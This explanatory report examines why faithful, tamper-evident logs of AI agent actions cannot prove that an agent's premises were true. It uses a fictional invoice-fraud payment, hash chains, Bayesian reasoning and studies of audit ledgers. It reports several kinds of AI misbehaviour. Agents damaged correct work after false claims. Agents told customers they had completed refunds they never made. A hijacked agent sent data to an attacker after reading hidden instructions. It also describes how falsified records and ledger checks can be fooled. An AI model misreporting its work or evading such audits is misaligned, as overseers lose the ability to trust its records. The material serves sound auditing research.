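# Why a faithful log of an AI agent's actions cannot certify that its premises were true

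## What does an agent's log record, and what does it leave out?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as web search, email, program code or payments. The software that runs the agent, called the harness, passes messages between the model and its tools. It usually also writes the action log, an ordered record of what the agent did in a run. Companies read these logs to find faults, auditors read them to check whether an agent followed its rules, and lawmakers have begun to ask for them. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events, starting in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others (Zhao, Li and colleagues, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, 2026).

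A log of an agent's actions is faithful if it has an accurate entry for everything its designers meant it to cover and nobody has changed it since. Many real logs fall short of this standard, and even a log that meets it can leave open whether the agent's premises were true. A premise is a claim about the world that a decision depended on, for instance that an invoice is genuine or that a customer has cancelled an order. It counts as a premise whether or not the model "believed" it in some fuller sense.

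### How an agent run works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Other agents work in much the same way. A run begins with a request from a user. The harness puts the request into a prompt with standing instructions and a list of available tools, may add documents it has retrieved for the task, and sends the prompt to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as opening a message or running a command. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This can go on for hundreds of calls before the model produces a message for the user. Many agents also write notes to a memory store, which later runs can read.

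Codex resends the whole conversation with each query, so a supplier's email and the user's own instructions reach the model as items in one growing list of text. Labels on the items mark their type or priority, but not whether they are true. A model can process only so much text at once, so when the list passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter one that represents the conversation so far, part of it in encrypted form. From then on, the model may be working from a condensed version of the supplier's email, so a reader who has the original still does not know exactly what information the model had.

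### What a typical log keeps

Logging tools for agents have largely converged on the vocabulary of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software. Its basic unit is the span, which *A^2E* (2026), a paper describing an auditing engine for agents, defines as an operation with a start and end time, a status and some context. Spans are nested, with the whole run at the top and model and tool calls beneath it, so a reader can see which operation led to which.

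OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still under development in April 2026, sort each field in a span by whether a tool must record it, should record it, or should record it only if the operator opts in.

| Step in the run | What a default log keeps | What it leaves out unless the operator opts in |
|---|---|---|
| Request | time, model name, conversation identifier | the user's text and the standing instructions |
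| Retrieval | time, identifier of the data source | the query and the list of documents found |
| Model reply | amount of text in and out, reason the model stopped | the reply itself |
| Tool call | name of the tool, identifier of the call | the arguments, such as payee and amount |
| Result | type of error, if the call failed | whatever the tool returned |
| Memory write | the same as any tool call, where the harness treats it as one | the note |

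By default, OpenTelemetry's conventions leave instructions, inputs and outputs out of the log because they are often sensitive and bulky, and privacy law may restrict who can store them. For production systems where these concerns apply, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and keeping a reference to it in the log. Even when a developer opts in to recording content, the log may not include the text of retrieved documents, since the conventions ask for only an identifier and a relevance score at a minimum. An investigator could then identify which document was retrieved, but not what it said at the time.

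*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that queries a database while the log omits both the query and the returned data. The log covers the action, but without enough detail for anyone to reconstruct it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly criticizes entries such as "selected tool A", which record the outcome but omit the alternatives and the evidence available at the time.

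Zhao and colleagues give an example of a better log, written for a fictional document agent. Its sample records include the agent's version, the user it acted for, the tool, the recipient of an email, the time, and a hash of the attachment, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file. The hash takes up little room and exposes no secrets, and anyone who still has the file can use the hash to prove that it is the same one. But if nobody kept the file, its contents cannot be recovered from the hash.

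### A payment of £48,000

A fictional company has a purchasing agent that pays its suppliers. The agent reads a notice that a supplier's bank account has changed. It updates the supplier's record, checks the next payment against its spending limit and pays £48,000. The log has four entries and includes the arguments of each call, which the default log omits.

| Entry | Time | Action | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
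| 1 | 09:14:02 | read message | message 7731, "Our new bank details" |
| 2 | 09:14:09 | update supplier | supplier 212, account now ends 4471 |
| 3 | 09:14:12 | check limit | £48,000, within limit |
| 4 | 09:14:15 | send payment | £48,000 to account ending 4471, accepted |

All four entries are accurate, even though the account belongs to a fraudster. The limit check, the only control in the log, worked correctly, but it tests only the size of a payment, not who receives it.

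The trick is much older than AI agents. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, classes it as an invoice and mandate scam, a form of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into authorising a transfer. Businesses and other non-personal customers lost £75.6 million to all authorised push payment fraud in 2025 and got back £34.6 million. According to Today's Conveyancer, a news site for property lawyers, invoice and mandate scams alone took £41.3 million from businesses and individuals in 2,305 cases. That total is low by the standards of recent years and averages about £18,000 a case. In the United States, IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, put 2025 losses from business email compromise, a wider category, at $3 billion. The bank's records of such a payment will usually be accurate, because the customer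 did authorise it.

### Hashes, chains, signatures and checkpoints

Engineers have good methods for showing that nobody has tampered with a log. Most of them start from a hash, a short string that a fixed procedure computes from any data. The same data always gives the same hash, even the smallest change gives a quite different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same hash as the first.

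A hash chain ties entries together by storing the hash of each entry in the next one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, gives a typical recipe using a standard procedure called SHA-256:

*h*(*n*) = SHA-256( *h*(*n* − 1), *n*, content of entry *n* )

Here *h*(*n*) is the hash of entry *n*, and the first entry uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash. The first three entries of the payment log might form the chain below, where the hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

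| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | read message 7731 | 0000 | 9c1e |
| 2 | account now ends 4471 | 9c1e | 52ab |
| 3 | £48,000, within limit | 52ab | e07d |

Suppose someone later changes the account in entry 2 from 4471 to 8820. A checker who recomputes the chain from the start gets b6f3 for entry 2, finds 52ab in the log, and reports a break. A more careful forger also overwrites 52ab with b6f3. The break then moves to entry 3, which still holds 52ab as the hash of its predecessor. To remove the break, the forger has to recompute entry 3 and every entry after it, which changes the chain's final hash from e07d to, say, 31c8.

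Anyone who controls the whole log can rewrite the chain this way, and it will pass every internal test. The remedy is an outside checkpoint, which is a copy of the latest hash held by another party or kept in storage that the log's owner cannot rewrite. Someone who kept e07d will see that 31c8 does not match. Zhao and colleagues point out that without such a copy, a chain that verifies may still have been rewritten.

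A digital signature adds the signer's identity. The signer computes it from the text with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this key signed exactly this text. The signature does not show that the text is correct. In *NovaFabric*, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026) presents a system that seals records of agent runs with signatures, trusted timestamps and an append-only log, and concedes that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record without any later check detecting it. Even with an honest key holder, the company in the payment example could sign its four accurate entries, lodge the final hash with its auditor, and still have an accurate record of a fraudulent payment.

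Few deployed logs come near this standard. Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of eleven tracing tools in June 2026 and found none that offered cryptographic protection against tampering with stored traces. That comparison relies on documentation alone, and NovaFabric competes with those tools. Nian and colleagues grade logs on a scale from no protection through append-only and hash-chained to signed, but even the top grade concerns only what happens to an entry after it is written.

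### Five questions about one log

When people ask whether they can trust an agent's log, they may mean any of five things:

1. Has anyone altered the record?
2. Is anything missing from it?
3. Did the source really say this?
4. Was what the source said true?
5. Did the agent rely on it?

Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints help protect log entries from alteration, but they do much less to reveal entries that were never written. If a harness didn't log a second payment, the chain would still verify, and finding the omission would require a record kept by someone else.

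Answering the question about the source takes more than a list of actions. Entry 1 shows that the agent opened message 7731. If the harness also kept the message, an auditor can read its wording, but the supplier's name at the bottom doesn't prove that the supplier sent it. Proving that requires separate evidence of origin, such as the sender's digital signature.

Even proof that the notice came from the supplier's mailbox would not show that it was true. Criminals who run this fraud sometimes break into a real email account and write from there, as Today's Conveyancer describes. A notice sent this way will pass a technical check on the mailbox. A dishonest clerk in the supplier's accounts department could send the same notice without a break-in. None of the four log entries bears on who owns the account ending 4471, which is a fact about a bank's customers.

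Of the five, reliance is the easiest to take for granted. An agent relied on a premise if its decision would have been different had the premise been absent or reversed. The log shows the payment thirteen seconds after the notice, but that doesn't establish that the notice caused it. Perhaps the agent had also fetched an invoice with the same new account number, and would have paid that account without the notice. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing evidence through agent runs, warns that two steps may be adjacent in a log only because of when they happened. To test whether one step depended on another, the survey proposes removing or changing the source and running the agent again, unless the harness itself triggered the step and logged the link. The survey also distinguishes influence from support. A document can support a claim even if no agent ever read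 the document, and an item can influence a whole run and later prove false. *AgentTrails* (2026) describes software that reconstructs such dependencies from chronological logs. The work is preliminary, and no benchmark with known answers yet exists to measure how often the reconstructions are right.

A faithful log can therefore establish at most whether anyone altered the record, whether anything is missing, and whether what the agent read matches the source. It can establish the last only if the harness kept the inputs and someone proved where they came from. Showing that the content was true, or that the agent relied on it, requires evidence from outside the log.

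### Planted, mistaken and outdated premises

The notice in the example is a poisoned premise, a false claim that someone planted on purpose. The company could also have sent its £48,000 to the wrong account without any fraud. A clerk might have mistyped a digit in a genuine notice from the supplier, so that the money went to a stranger. Or the only notice on file might have been an old one, correct when the supplier wrote it but out of date since the supplier closed that account. The four log entries could be identical in every case, except for the message number and the account digits.

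The best way to catch a false premise depends on why it is false. A fraudster chooses the false claim with the company's checks in mind, and may plant a matching invoice or answer the telephone number printed on the notice. A clerk's slip is accidental, so comparing it with a second document has a fair chance of exposing it. An outdated premise will often agree with every other document of its age, so it is more useful to find out when the claim was last known to be true. The times in an action log do not supply that date. Entry 1 records, to the second, when the agent read the notice, but not how old the information in it was.

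## Why can a perfect log not settle whether the premises were true?

An auditor who has only the purchasing agent's log can't tell whether the account ending 4471 belonged to the supplier or to a fraudster. Zhao and colleagues formalize this reasoning in a short lemma, although they had a different kind of claim in mind.

### The same-records lemma

Zhao and colleagues study claims that all of an agent's actions in some period followed a stated policy, for instance that a person approved every email it sent outside the firm. An auditor applies a decision rule to the records and gets one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. A rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. A rule that always returned "undecidable" would therefore be sound but useless.

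A world here is one possible history of the period, including the records it produced. The lemma concerns two worlds in which the rule reads the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. A sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. Because the rule reads the same records, it returns the same verdict in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world where it is true, which leaves only "undecidable".

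In the paper's illustration, an agent sends three emails, the last without approval, and omits that one from its log. Its log then matches that of an agent that sent only the two approved emails. If a mail gateway run by another team lists the third email, the two cases no longer have the same records, and the lemma doesn't apply.

### Two worlds with one payment log

Zhao and colleagues proved the lemma for claims about whether an agent's actions met a policy. Applying it to premises extends their result to claims about the world outside the agent, such as "the account ending 4471 belongs to the supplier." The proof doesn't depend on what the claim is about, so it also holds for premises as long as two suitable worlds are possible.

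In the genuine world, the supplier has moved to a new bank and its clerk emails a notice of the change. In the forged world, a criminal who has broken into the clerk's mailbox sends the same text at the same time.

| | Genuine world | Forged world |
|---|---|---|
| Author of message 7731 | the supplier's clerk | a criminal in the clerk's mailbox |
| Owner of the account ending 4471 | the supplier | the criminal |
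| Entry 1 | read message 7731 | read message 7731 |
| Entry 2 | account now ends 4471 | account now ends 4471 |
| Entry 3 | £48,000, within limit | £48,000, within limit |
| Entry 4 | payment accepted | payment accepted |
| Hash of entry 3 | e07d | e07d |

FBI IC3's *Business Email Compromise* (2024) describes mailbox takeovers as a frequent route for this fraud, so the forged world is realistic. The agent receives the text of the notice but has no access to the bank's customer records, so its behaviour can't depend on who owns the account, and the logs can match. The lemma requires only that the same log could arise in both worlds, so it holds even though two runs on the same notice might differ because language models choose their words partly at random.

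A second record of the agent's actions solves the problem in the missing-email example, but not here, because this log is already complete. The mail gateway would record that the message arrived and the company's bank would record that the money left, and both records would be the same in either world. To tell the two worlds apart, the auditor needs a record whose content depends on who owns the account, such as the receiving bank's customer file.

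The agent can't check such a premise any better than the auditor can, and agents often treat the question as settled. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents completed a task correctly and were then falsely told that the work was wrong. The agents couldn't access the systems that held the deciding facts, so the right response was to keep the work and ask for the missing evidence. Across 14 recent models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, false claims led agents to damage correct work in up to 60% of runs. Stronger models often damaged the work even after finding the evidence in their favour. A faithful log of one of these runs would accurately record a harmful change that the agent made because of a false premise.

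### What a verified log does to the odds

Taken strictly, the lemma applies to much more than logs. Suppose the company phones the supplier on a number it already has on file. If a criminal has an accomplice in the supplier's office, the accomplice could still confirm a forged notice. A sound rule would therefore have to return "undecidable" even after the call, although the call is obviously worth making.

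Philosophers have a similar problem with knowledge in general, since some far-fetched error is nearly always possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* describes one response, which is that knowing something requires ruling out only the relevant alternatives. Defenders of this view have trouble saying which alternatives are relevant. A forged payment notice is surely relevant, since FBI IC3 counted 305,033 incidents of business email compromise worldwide between October 2013 and December 2023. Assigning probabilities to the alternatives avoids the need for a sharp line between relevant and irrelevant ones, and also shows how a phone call differs from a hash check.

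The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose 98% of such notices are genuine and the rest are forged (all the rates in this example are invented). The odds that a notice is genuine are then 98 to 2, or 49 to 1.

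A criminal who forges the notice doesn't need to alter the log, so the log is equally likely to pass verification whether the notice is genuine or forged. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 49 to 1, a probability of 98%.

Now suppose a call to the number on file confirms 95% of genuine changes and 2% of forged ones.

- If the call confirms the change, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5. The odds become 49 × 47.5 = 2,327.5 to 1, and the probability is 2,327.5 / 2,328.5, or about 99.96%.
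- If it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.98, or about 0.051. The odds become 49 × 0.051, or about 2.5 to 1, and the probability is 2.5 / 3.5, or about 71%.

The same figures are easier to follow as counts. The table assumes 10,000 notices and logs that all pass verification.

| | Genuine | Forged | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any check | 9,800 | 200 | 98% |
| Log passes verification | 9,800 | 200 | 98% |
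| Call confirms | 9,310 | 4 | 99.96% |
| Call does not confirm | 490 | 196 | 71% |

Even after a failed call, the notice is more likely genuine than forged, because genuine notices are much more common and some calls go unanswered. The company should still hold the payment. If paying on a forged notice means losing the whole £48,000, the expected loss from paying is £960 before any check and still £960 after verifying the log. It falls to about £21 after a call that confirms the change and rises to about £13,700 after one that doesn't.

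The starting figure of 98% is the company's own estimate, and Bayes' rule can't supply it. A more suspicious company might start at 80%. Verifying the log would leave that figure unchanged, while a confirming call would raise it to about 99.5%.

The likelihood ratio is exactly 1 only if forgery and log tampering are unrelated, and an insider might do both. If one forgery in ten came with an altered log that failed verification, a log that passed would have a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11. That would raise the probability from 98% to about 98.2%, so passing verification would be only weak evidence.

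Berger (2014), in *When ‘neutral’ evidence still has probative value*, shows that a likelihood ratio of 1 makes evidence neutral only when the two hypotheses exclude each other and cover every possibility. Berger's example is Barry George, who successfully appealed against his conviction for the murder of the television presenter Jill Dando, mainly on the argument that firearm residue had a likelihood ratio of 1. Berger finds that the residue may not have been neutral on the judgment's own reasoning.

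The labels "genuine" and "forged" don't cover a notice that has a mistyped digit or is out of date. It is safer to compare "the account belongs to the supplier" with "it does not". Verifying the log still tells the company almost nothing, but the figures for the call would change, because a supplier who sent a notice with a typing error will confirm it unless the caller reads the account number aloud.

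Berger also warns that evidence about whether a suspect was at the scene generally can't replace evidence about guilt. Likewise, evidence about where message 7731 came from generally can't replace evidence about who owns the account.

### The limit as researchers and standards bodies state it

Many people who work on trustworthy records make a similar point. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of ways to identify agents and hold them accountable, call it a category error to assume that cryptographic correctness implies semantic correctness. They describe an agent that an attacker has hijacked with instructions hidden in the text it reads. Secure hardware runs the agent's code exactly as loaded, and a cryptographic proof correctly shows that the agent had permission to open a database. The agent then sends the data to the attacker. This example concerns the agent's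 intent rather than its premises, but the problem is similar because every check gives the same result whether or not someone has hijacked the agent.

Brömme (2026), in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes*, comes closer to addressing premises, noting that a record can pass every integrity check and still state something false. Brömme examines hashes, signatures and the other usual mechanisms one at a time, and treats the truth of the content as a limitation throughout the model. The model is conceptual, and Brömme did not test it on a working system.

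The web standards body W3C builds the same distinction into its format for signed digital credentials, such as driving licences and degree certificates. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that a credential is an authentic and current statement by its issuer, and states that this does not imply the claims in it are true. Whoever receives the credential decides separately whether to rely on those claims, a step the specification calls validation.

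*From Agent Traces to Trust* describes the trustworthiness of a trace as independent of the correctness of its content. If someone wrongly infers that a document supports a claim, signing the trace preserves the mistake.

*Hearsay* (2026) reports an experiment in which examiners received an independent ledger of an agent's run along with the agent's own record. For one examiner, the share of corroborated findings rose by 5.3 percentage points on the main set of runs and fell by 1.4 points on runs from another vendor. Most of what examiners cited from the ledger was the agent's own words, and a ledger can show only that the agent produced those words, not that they were true.

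### What a log can still settle

The lemma applies only when the records match, and careless forgers often leave differences. FBI IC3 advises checking the sender's address and watching for links with misspelled domain names. If the harness kept message 7731 and the sender's domain has one letter wrong, an auditor can find strong evidence against the notice in the log. The log would still pass its hash check, so the auditor has to read the content to notice the error.

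Suppose a misspelled domain appears in 40% of forged notices and 0.1% of genuine ones. Finding a misspelled domain would cut the probability that the notice is genuine from 98% to about 11%. Finding none would raise it only to about 98.8%, because a criminal who writes from the supplier's real mailbox leaves no such clue.

A single record can also refute a claim. Zhao and colleagues prove that one authenticated violation contradicts a claim that every action met a policy, provided the log that should hold the approvals is complete. Supporting the claim takes much more, namely records that would have revealed any violation. General premises, such as "this supplier never changes its bank details by email", are likewise easier to refute than to support. This difference mostly disappears for a premise about one fact. A reliable bank record of who owns the account would refute the notice if it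 named a stranger and support it if it named the supplier.

A log can sometimes show that a message is false without showing which one. If two messages in the log name different accounts as the supplier's only account on the same day, at least one of them is false.

Premises about the logged system itself are the main exception. An agent may rely on having already checked a limit or sent a refund, and a complete log is direct evidence of whether it did. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a harness that signs a receipt for every tool call, using a key the model can't access. If the receipt for an email search records three results and the model reports five, the software flags the mismatch. Basu tested the harness on 1,800 constructed scenarios, 1,200 of them with planted errors. It caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong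 counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. Errors that arise naturally may be harder to catch.

The method is much less useful for checking claims about the outside world. If an agent says Reuters forecasts higher interest rates, the receipts can confirm that the agent fetched a Reuters page, but not that rates will rise.

Even when the records settle a premise, a reader may draw the wrong conclusion. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed runs in simulated customer service. In 616 of them, the agent told the customer it had done something it had not, such as processing a refund that doesn't appear in the database. Advani then asked language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge from the transcripts whether the agents had succeeded. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect,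 largely because they trusted confident closing messages. Today's models may do better. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on the same kind of run, so the transcripts contained information that the judges missed.

### Logging every input

A reader might object that the payment log records too little, and that an auditor could work out what went wrong if the harness kept everything the agent read, including the full notice and its technical headers.

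A fuller log does help, because it rules out the possibility that the agent misread or invented the notice, and it preserves clues such as a misspelled domain. Stronger tools can also establish where an input came from. For example, the web proofs in *VET Your Agent* (2025) certify that a response came from the named server.

When the inputs are on file, an auditor can also compare what an agent read with what it reported. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) proposes such a check, called data faithfulness, which tests whether the agent accurately reported what its tools returned. This would catch an agent that misquoted the new account number, but not one that copied the number correctly from a forged notice.

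The log records the notice as one of the agent's inputs, and even a perfect record is the same whether the notice is genuine or forged. The log can help distinguish the two cases only if the agent also received something that would probably have been different had the notice been false, such as the supplier's answer to a phone call. Someone has to get that answer before the harness can log it, and the logged answer is only as reliable as the call, which in the example misses 2% of forgeries.

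### Correct outcomes

An agent's premises may still be false even if its decisions keep turning out well, because a true conclusion can be reached from a false premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the eighth-century philosopher Dharmottara, in which thirsty travellers see a mirage and take it for water. When they reach the spot, they happen to find water under a rock, so their belief that there was water there was true only by luck.

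An agent can be lucky in the same way. Suppose it pays an invoice because a delivery note shows that the goods have arrived. The note is for a different order, but the invoiced goods happen to have arrived that morning. The company owed the money, so nobody investigates. The next time the agent mixes up two delivery notes, it may pay for goods that never came.

Benchmarks that score agents only on results can hide problems of this sort. Cao and colleagues re-examined runs by GPT-5 and two other models on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of the runs the benchmark counted as successes involved a violation, such as breaking a company policy or misstating it to the customer. GPT-5 did most of the grading, so the exact shares depend on its judgement. The violations were procedural and not all of them were false premises,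 but they show that we can infer little from a correct result about how an agent reached it.

Outcomes are still evidence, and very good evidence for some premises. If the supplier writes to say that the £48,000 has arrived, the account was almost certainly the supplier's. But that letter comes from outside the log, and only after the money has gone. If the account was the criminal's, the first sign may be an overdue-invoice reminder from the supplier weeks later.

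## Who writes the log, and can anyone check it?

The payment log in the example is accurate and complete only by assumption. With a real log, someone has to establish both, often from the log alone. The harness usually writes that log, so an auditor is relying on the software under audit.

### Records with one writer

A record that a company keeps about its own agent can still be useful. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a bank whose chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators need to know which version of the model was running, with what settings, and who approved its release. Many companies scatter these facts across configuration files and email threads, and the paper proposes collecting them in one append-only trail. That would help a bank find its own mistake, but it would do less for a customer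 who doubts the bank's account, because the bank writes the trail.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, recommend that organisations sign the records of their own agents' actions. They add that a signature proves only that the signer has committed to the record's accuracy, not that the action happened. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, treats any record that the agent can rewrite as self-report, however detailed. American broker-dealers must already protect their electronic records against undetected changes, but according to the survey, it is unsettled whether an agent's prompts and retrieved documents count as records.

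Basu's proposed signed tool receipts have the same weakness. The harness issues one receipt per tool call and keeps them all, so it can detect when a model invents a call or leaves one out of its answer. Both checks assume that the harness issued every receipt it should have. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) points out that the receipts offer no defence against a compromised operator, who controls the software that signs them.

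*Hearsay* audited sixteen deployed agent frameworks with public source code, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three frameworks kept an append-only log that they wrote themselves, and the other thirteen kept no such log. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another vendor agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts and also found no framework that passed.

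### Wrong records that look right

*Hearsay* then tested what a hash chain would add by building one into aider, a coding harness, and modifying aider to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs, aider left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph the model never wrote, which said that every test had passed. The chain verified on all 28 records because aider had computed the hashes from the false text.

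Similar gaps arise by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends several at once, or adds an argument that SWE-agent doesn't recognise, SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for another, without saving the rejected reply or the rejection. In 28 unmodified runs with GPT-5.5, the records omitted 37 of the model's 412 tool calls, and 19 of the 28 records were missing at least one. The rejected calls never ran, so the records may still be correct lists of completed actions, but they omit some of what the model tried to do. Most harnesses kept better records. Of 365 unaltered records, the team found 33 that would mislead a reader, and 31 of those were from SWE-agent.

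Records can also contain actions that the agent never took. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examines the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ranks agents and publishes records of their runs. In its airline customer-service test, the grading software replays the correct actions through the same function that the agent used. That function adds every action to a single list, which the leaderboard stored as the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of them, the agent had made no tool calls, yet the record showed the full correct sequence. The maintainers confirmed the error and posted a warning, but left the archived records unchanged.

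### What readers notice

*Hearsay* tested whether an attentive reader could spot such faults. Five harnesses each ran fourteen coding tasks twice, for a total of 140 runs. Eight of the tasks were modelled on real production failures, and six came from a public benchmark. The researchers then copied 115 of the records and changed each copy in one place by removing, rewriting or adding an entry. Language models from three vendors and human volunteers read the records one at a time, with three volunteers to each record.

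The team also checked how well the models judged their own evidence. Each model had to quote the passages behind its answers and label as "corroborated" any passage that rested on more than the agent's own words. The team used a fixed rule to determine who had written each passage.

| Reader | Altered records flagged | Unaltered records flagged | Evidence the reader called corroborated | Evidence the rule found corroborated |
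|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 87% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 94% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 96% | 41% |
| Humans, by majority | 37% | 10% | not measured | not measured |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five genuine records. The team had refined the alterations until a Claude model, shown both versions side by side, could not reliably pick the altered one, so cruder tampering would be easier to notice.

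The models were much better at finding the fault in the code. With the record, they named it in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% from the final code alone. But all three overrated their evidence by 18 to 55 percentage points, even under a lenient rule that counted tool output the harness itself had filed. A reader who overrates the evidence can reach the right answer and still misjudge which parts of a log to trust.

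Omissions were especially hard to detect. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected more of the honest records (11 of 14) than of those with a missing reply (8 of 14). A stronger model might do better on some of these records, but no reader can find an omission that leaves no trace in the text.

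### A second writer

The remedy is for a party outside the control of the agent and the harness to keep its own record of the same events. *Hearsay* builds such a record from the harness's traffic with the model and its actions on the computer, neither of which the harness can avoid. A separate program relays every request to the model and copies both the request and the reply. Other software logs each process that starts and each file that changes. Together these entries form a ledger that the harness can't alter.

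A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record. The harness left out any message that appears only in the ledger, and it invented or rewrote any message that appears only in the record. This comparison exposed SWE-agent's missing calls and caught all 28 false aider records.

For a stricter test, the team fixed the comparison rules before running three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5, which produced 84 new records. The program read each record on its own, without a clean copy for reference.

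| Type of alteration | Caught |
|---|---|
| Entry added | 19 of 19 |
| Entry rewritten | 16 of 17 |
| Entry removed | 29 of 30 |
| Total | 64 of 66 |

The check for added and rewritten entries flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions flagged 15, all from SWE-agent. Those flags were correct because the records lacked tool calls.

Fixing the rules in advance mattered. On an earlier set of records, the program caught 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions the team had named beforehand, it would also have flagged 37 of 115 genuine records. The team reduced the 37 to one by adding exceptions after reading some of the records.

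The team also gave a language model the rules and asked it to add false entries that would escape detection. The original check caught all 65 of its newly written entries but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record. A repaired version caught all 50 attempts in the second round.

A company that operates both the agent and the ledger could rewrite both. However, the model's provider keeps its own copies of the model calls. The team retrieved these copies for all 708 calls in the stricter test, and every one matched the ledger exactly. Without an outside copy, the ledger can still reveal a faulty harness, but it can't reveal whether the company falsified the records.

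Figuera assigns the logging to the services that the agent calls. Each service signs a receipt of what it observed, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. In the payment example, the bank would sign the receipt, and the company running the agent couldn't forge the bank's signature. But an agent that acts without calling a participating service leaves no receipt, and a dishonest service can sign a false one. The public log might also return only ten receipts when twenty exist, and all ten would still pass verification. Figuera acknowledges that no service has adopted the scheme yet.

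### When the model gets false results too

A copy of the model's traffic can't reveal that a harness is misinforming the model, because the false information enters the ledger too. *Hearsay* tested this on 14 runs, using a harness modified to replace a failing test's output with a passing result before it reached either the model or the record. In the 11 runs that had a failing result to replace, the agent continued on the false premise that the test had passed. The harness's record matched the ledger's copy of the traffic because both contained the false result.

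The other half of the ledger contained the test program's real exit code, the number a program returns when it ends to show whether it succeeded. Comparing that code with the reported result exposed the deception in all 11 runs and flagged none of 14 ordinary ones.

The false results did little harm, since the model fixed the fault anyway in 12 of the 14 runs. In the other two, Claude correctly judged that the fault remained when it read only the harness's record, but wrongly judged that the model had fixed it when it also had the ledger. Two runs are too few to establish a pattern, but they illustrate how a second copy of a false statement can look like confirmation.

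The ledger could show that this premise was false because the premise concerned an event on the computer it monitored. Even so, it recorded only the exit code, so it could show that the test failed but not what the test's real output was.

### One claim, five states of evidence

Second writers don't have to be special software, since many companies already run systems that record some of what their agents do. Zhao and colleagues work through an example with invented records, in which a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. They turn this into a claim an auditor can check: every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met a written policy. Under the policy, a person must first approve a grant, which is a signed permission naming the recipient and the hash of the attachment.

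The relevant records are the agent's log of its actions, an authorization server's log of the grants, and a mail gateway's log of deliveries. The paper covers five states of the evidence.

| State | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent's settings allow email to any domain and include an approval step | March claim undecidable, because settings don't show what the agent sent |
| B | All three logs agree on an email's recipient and attachment, and the server shows an approval four seconds before delivery | This email met the policy |
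| C | The gateway shows an email to a press address. The agent's log has a confirmation from its chat window, but the server's complete log has no grant | March claim contradicted |
| D | The agent's log names no grant for an email, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed, hash-chained log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four, and the fourth has no grant | Undecidable for the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account |

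In state C, someone apparently clicked to confirm, but the agent's own interface recorded the click, and the policy requires a grant from the server. In state D, the surviving records contain no grant, but one may have existed, so reporting a violation would be a mistake. Nian and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in agent logs, where a missing step may never have happened or may have gone unrecorded. They suggest that explicit markers for the start and end of each phase might help.

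Zhao and colleagues derive three conditions that the evidence must meet before an auditor can support a claim of this kind.

The evidence must rule out violations that nobody recorded. The agent's log can't do this alone, by the same-records lemma, because the agent could have left out an unapproved email. A mail gateway solves this only if every external email has to pass through it.

An independent record must show that a person approved the specific action and its details. For the £48,000 payment, the approval would have to name the amount and the account, because a general "yes, go ahead" could apply to any payment.

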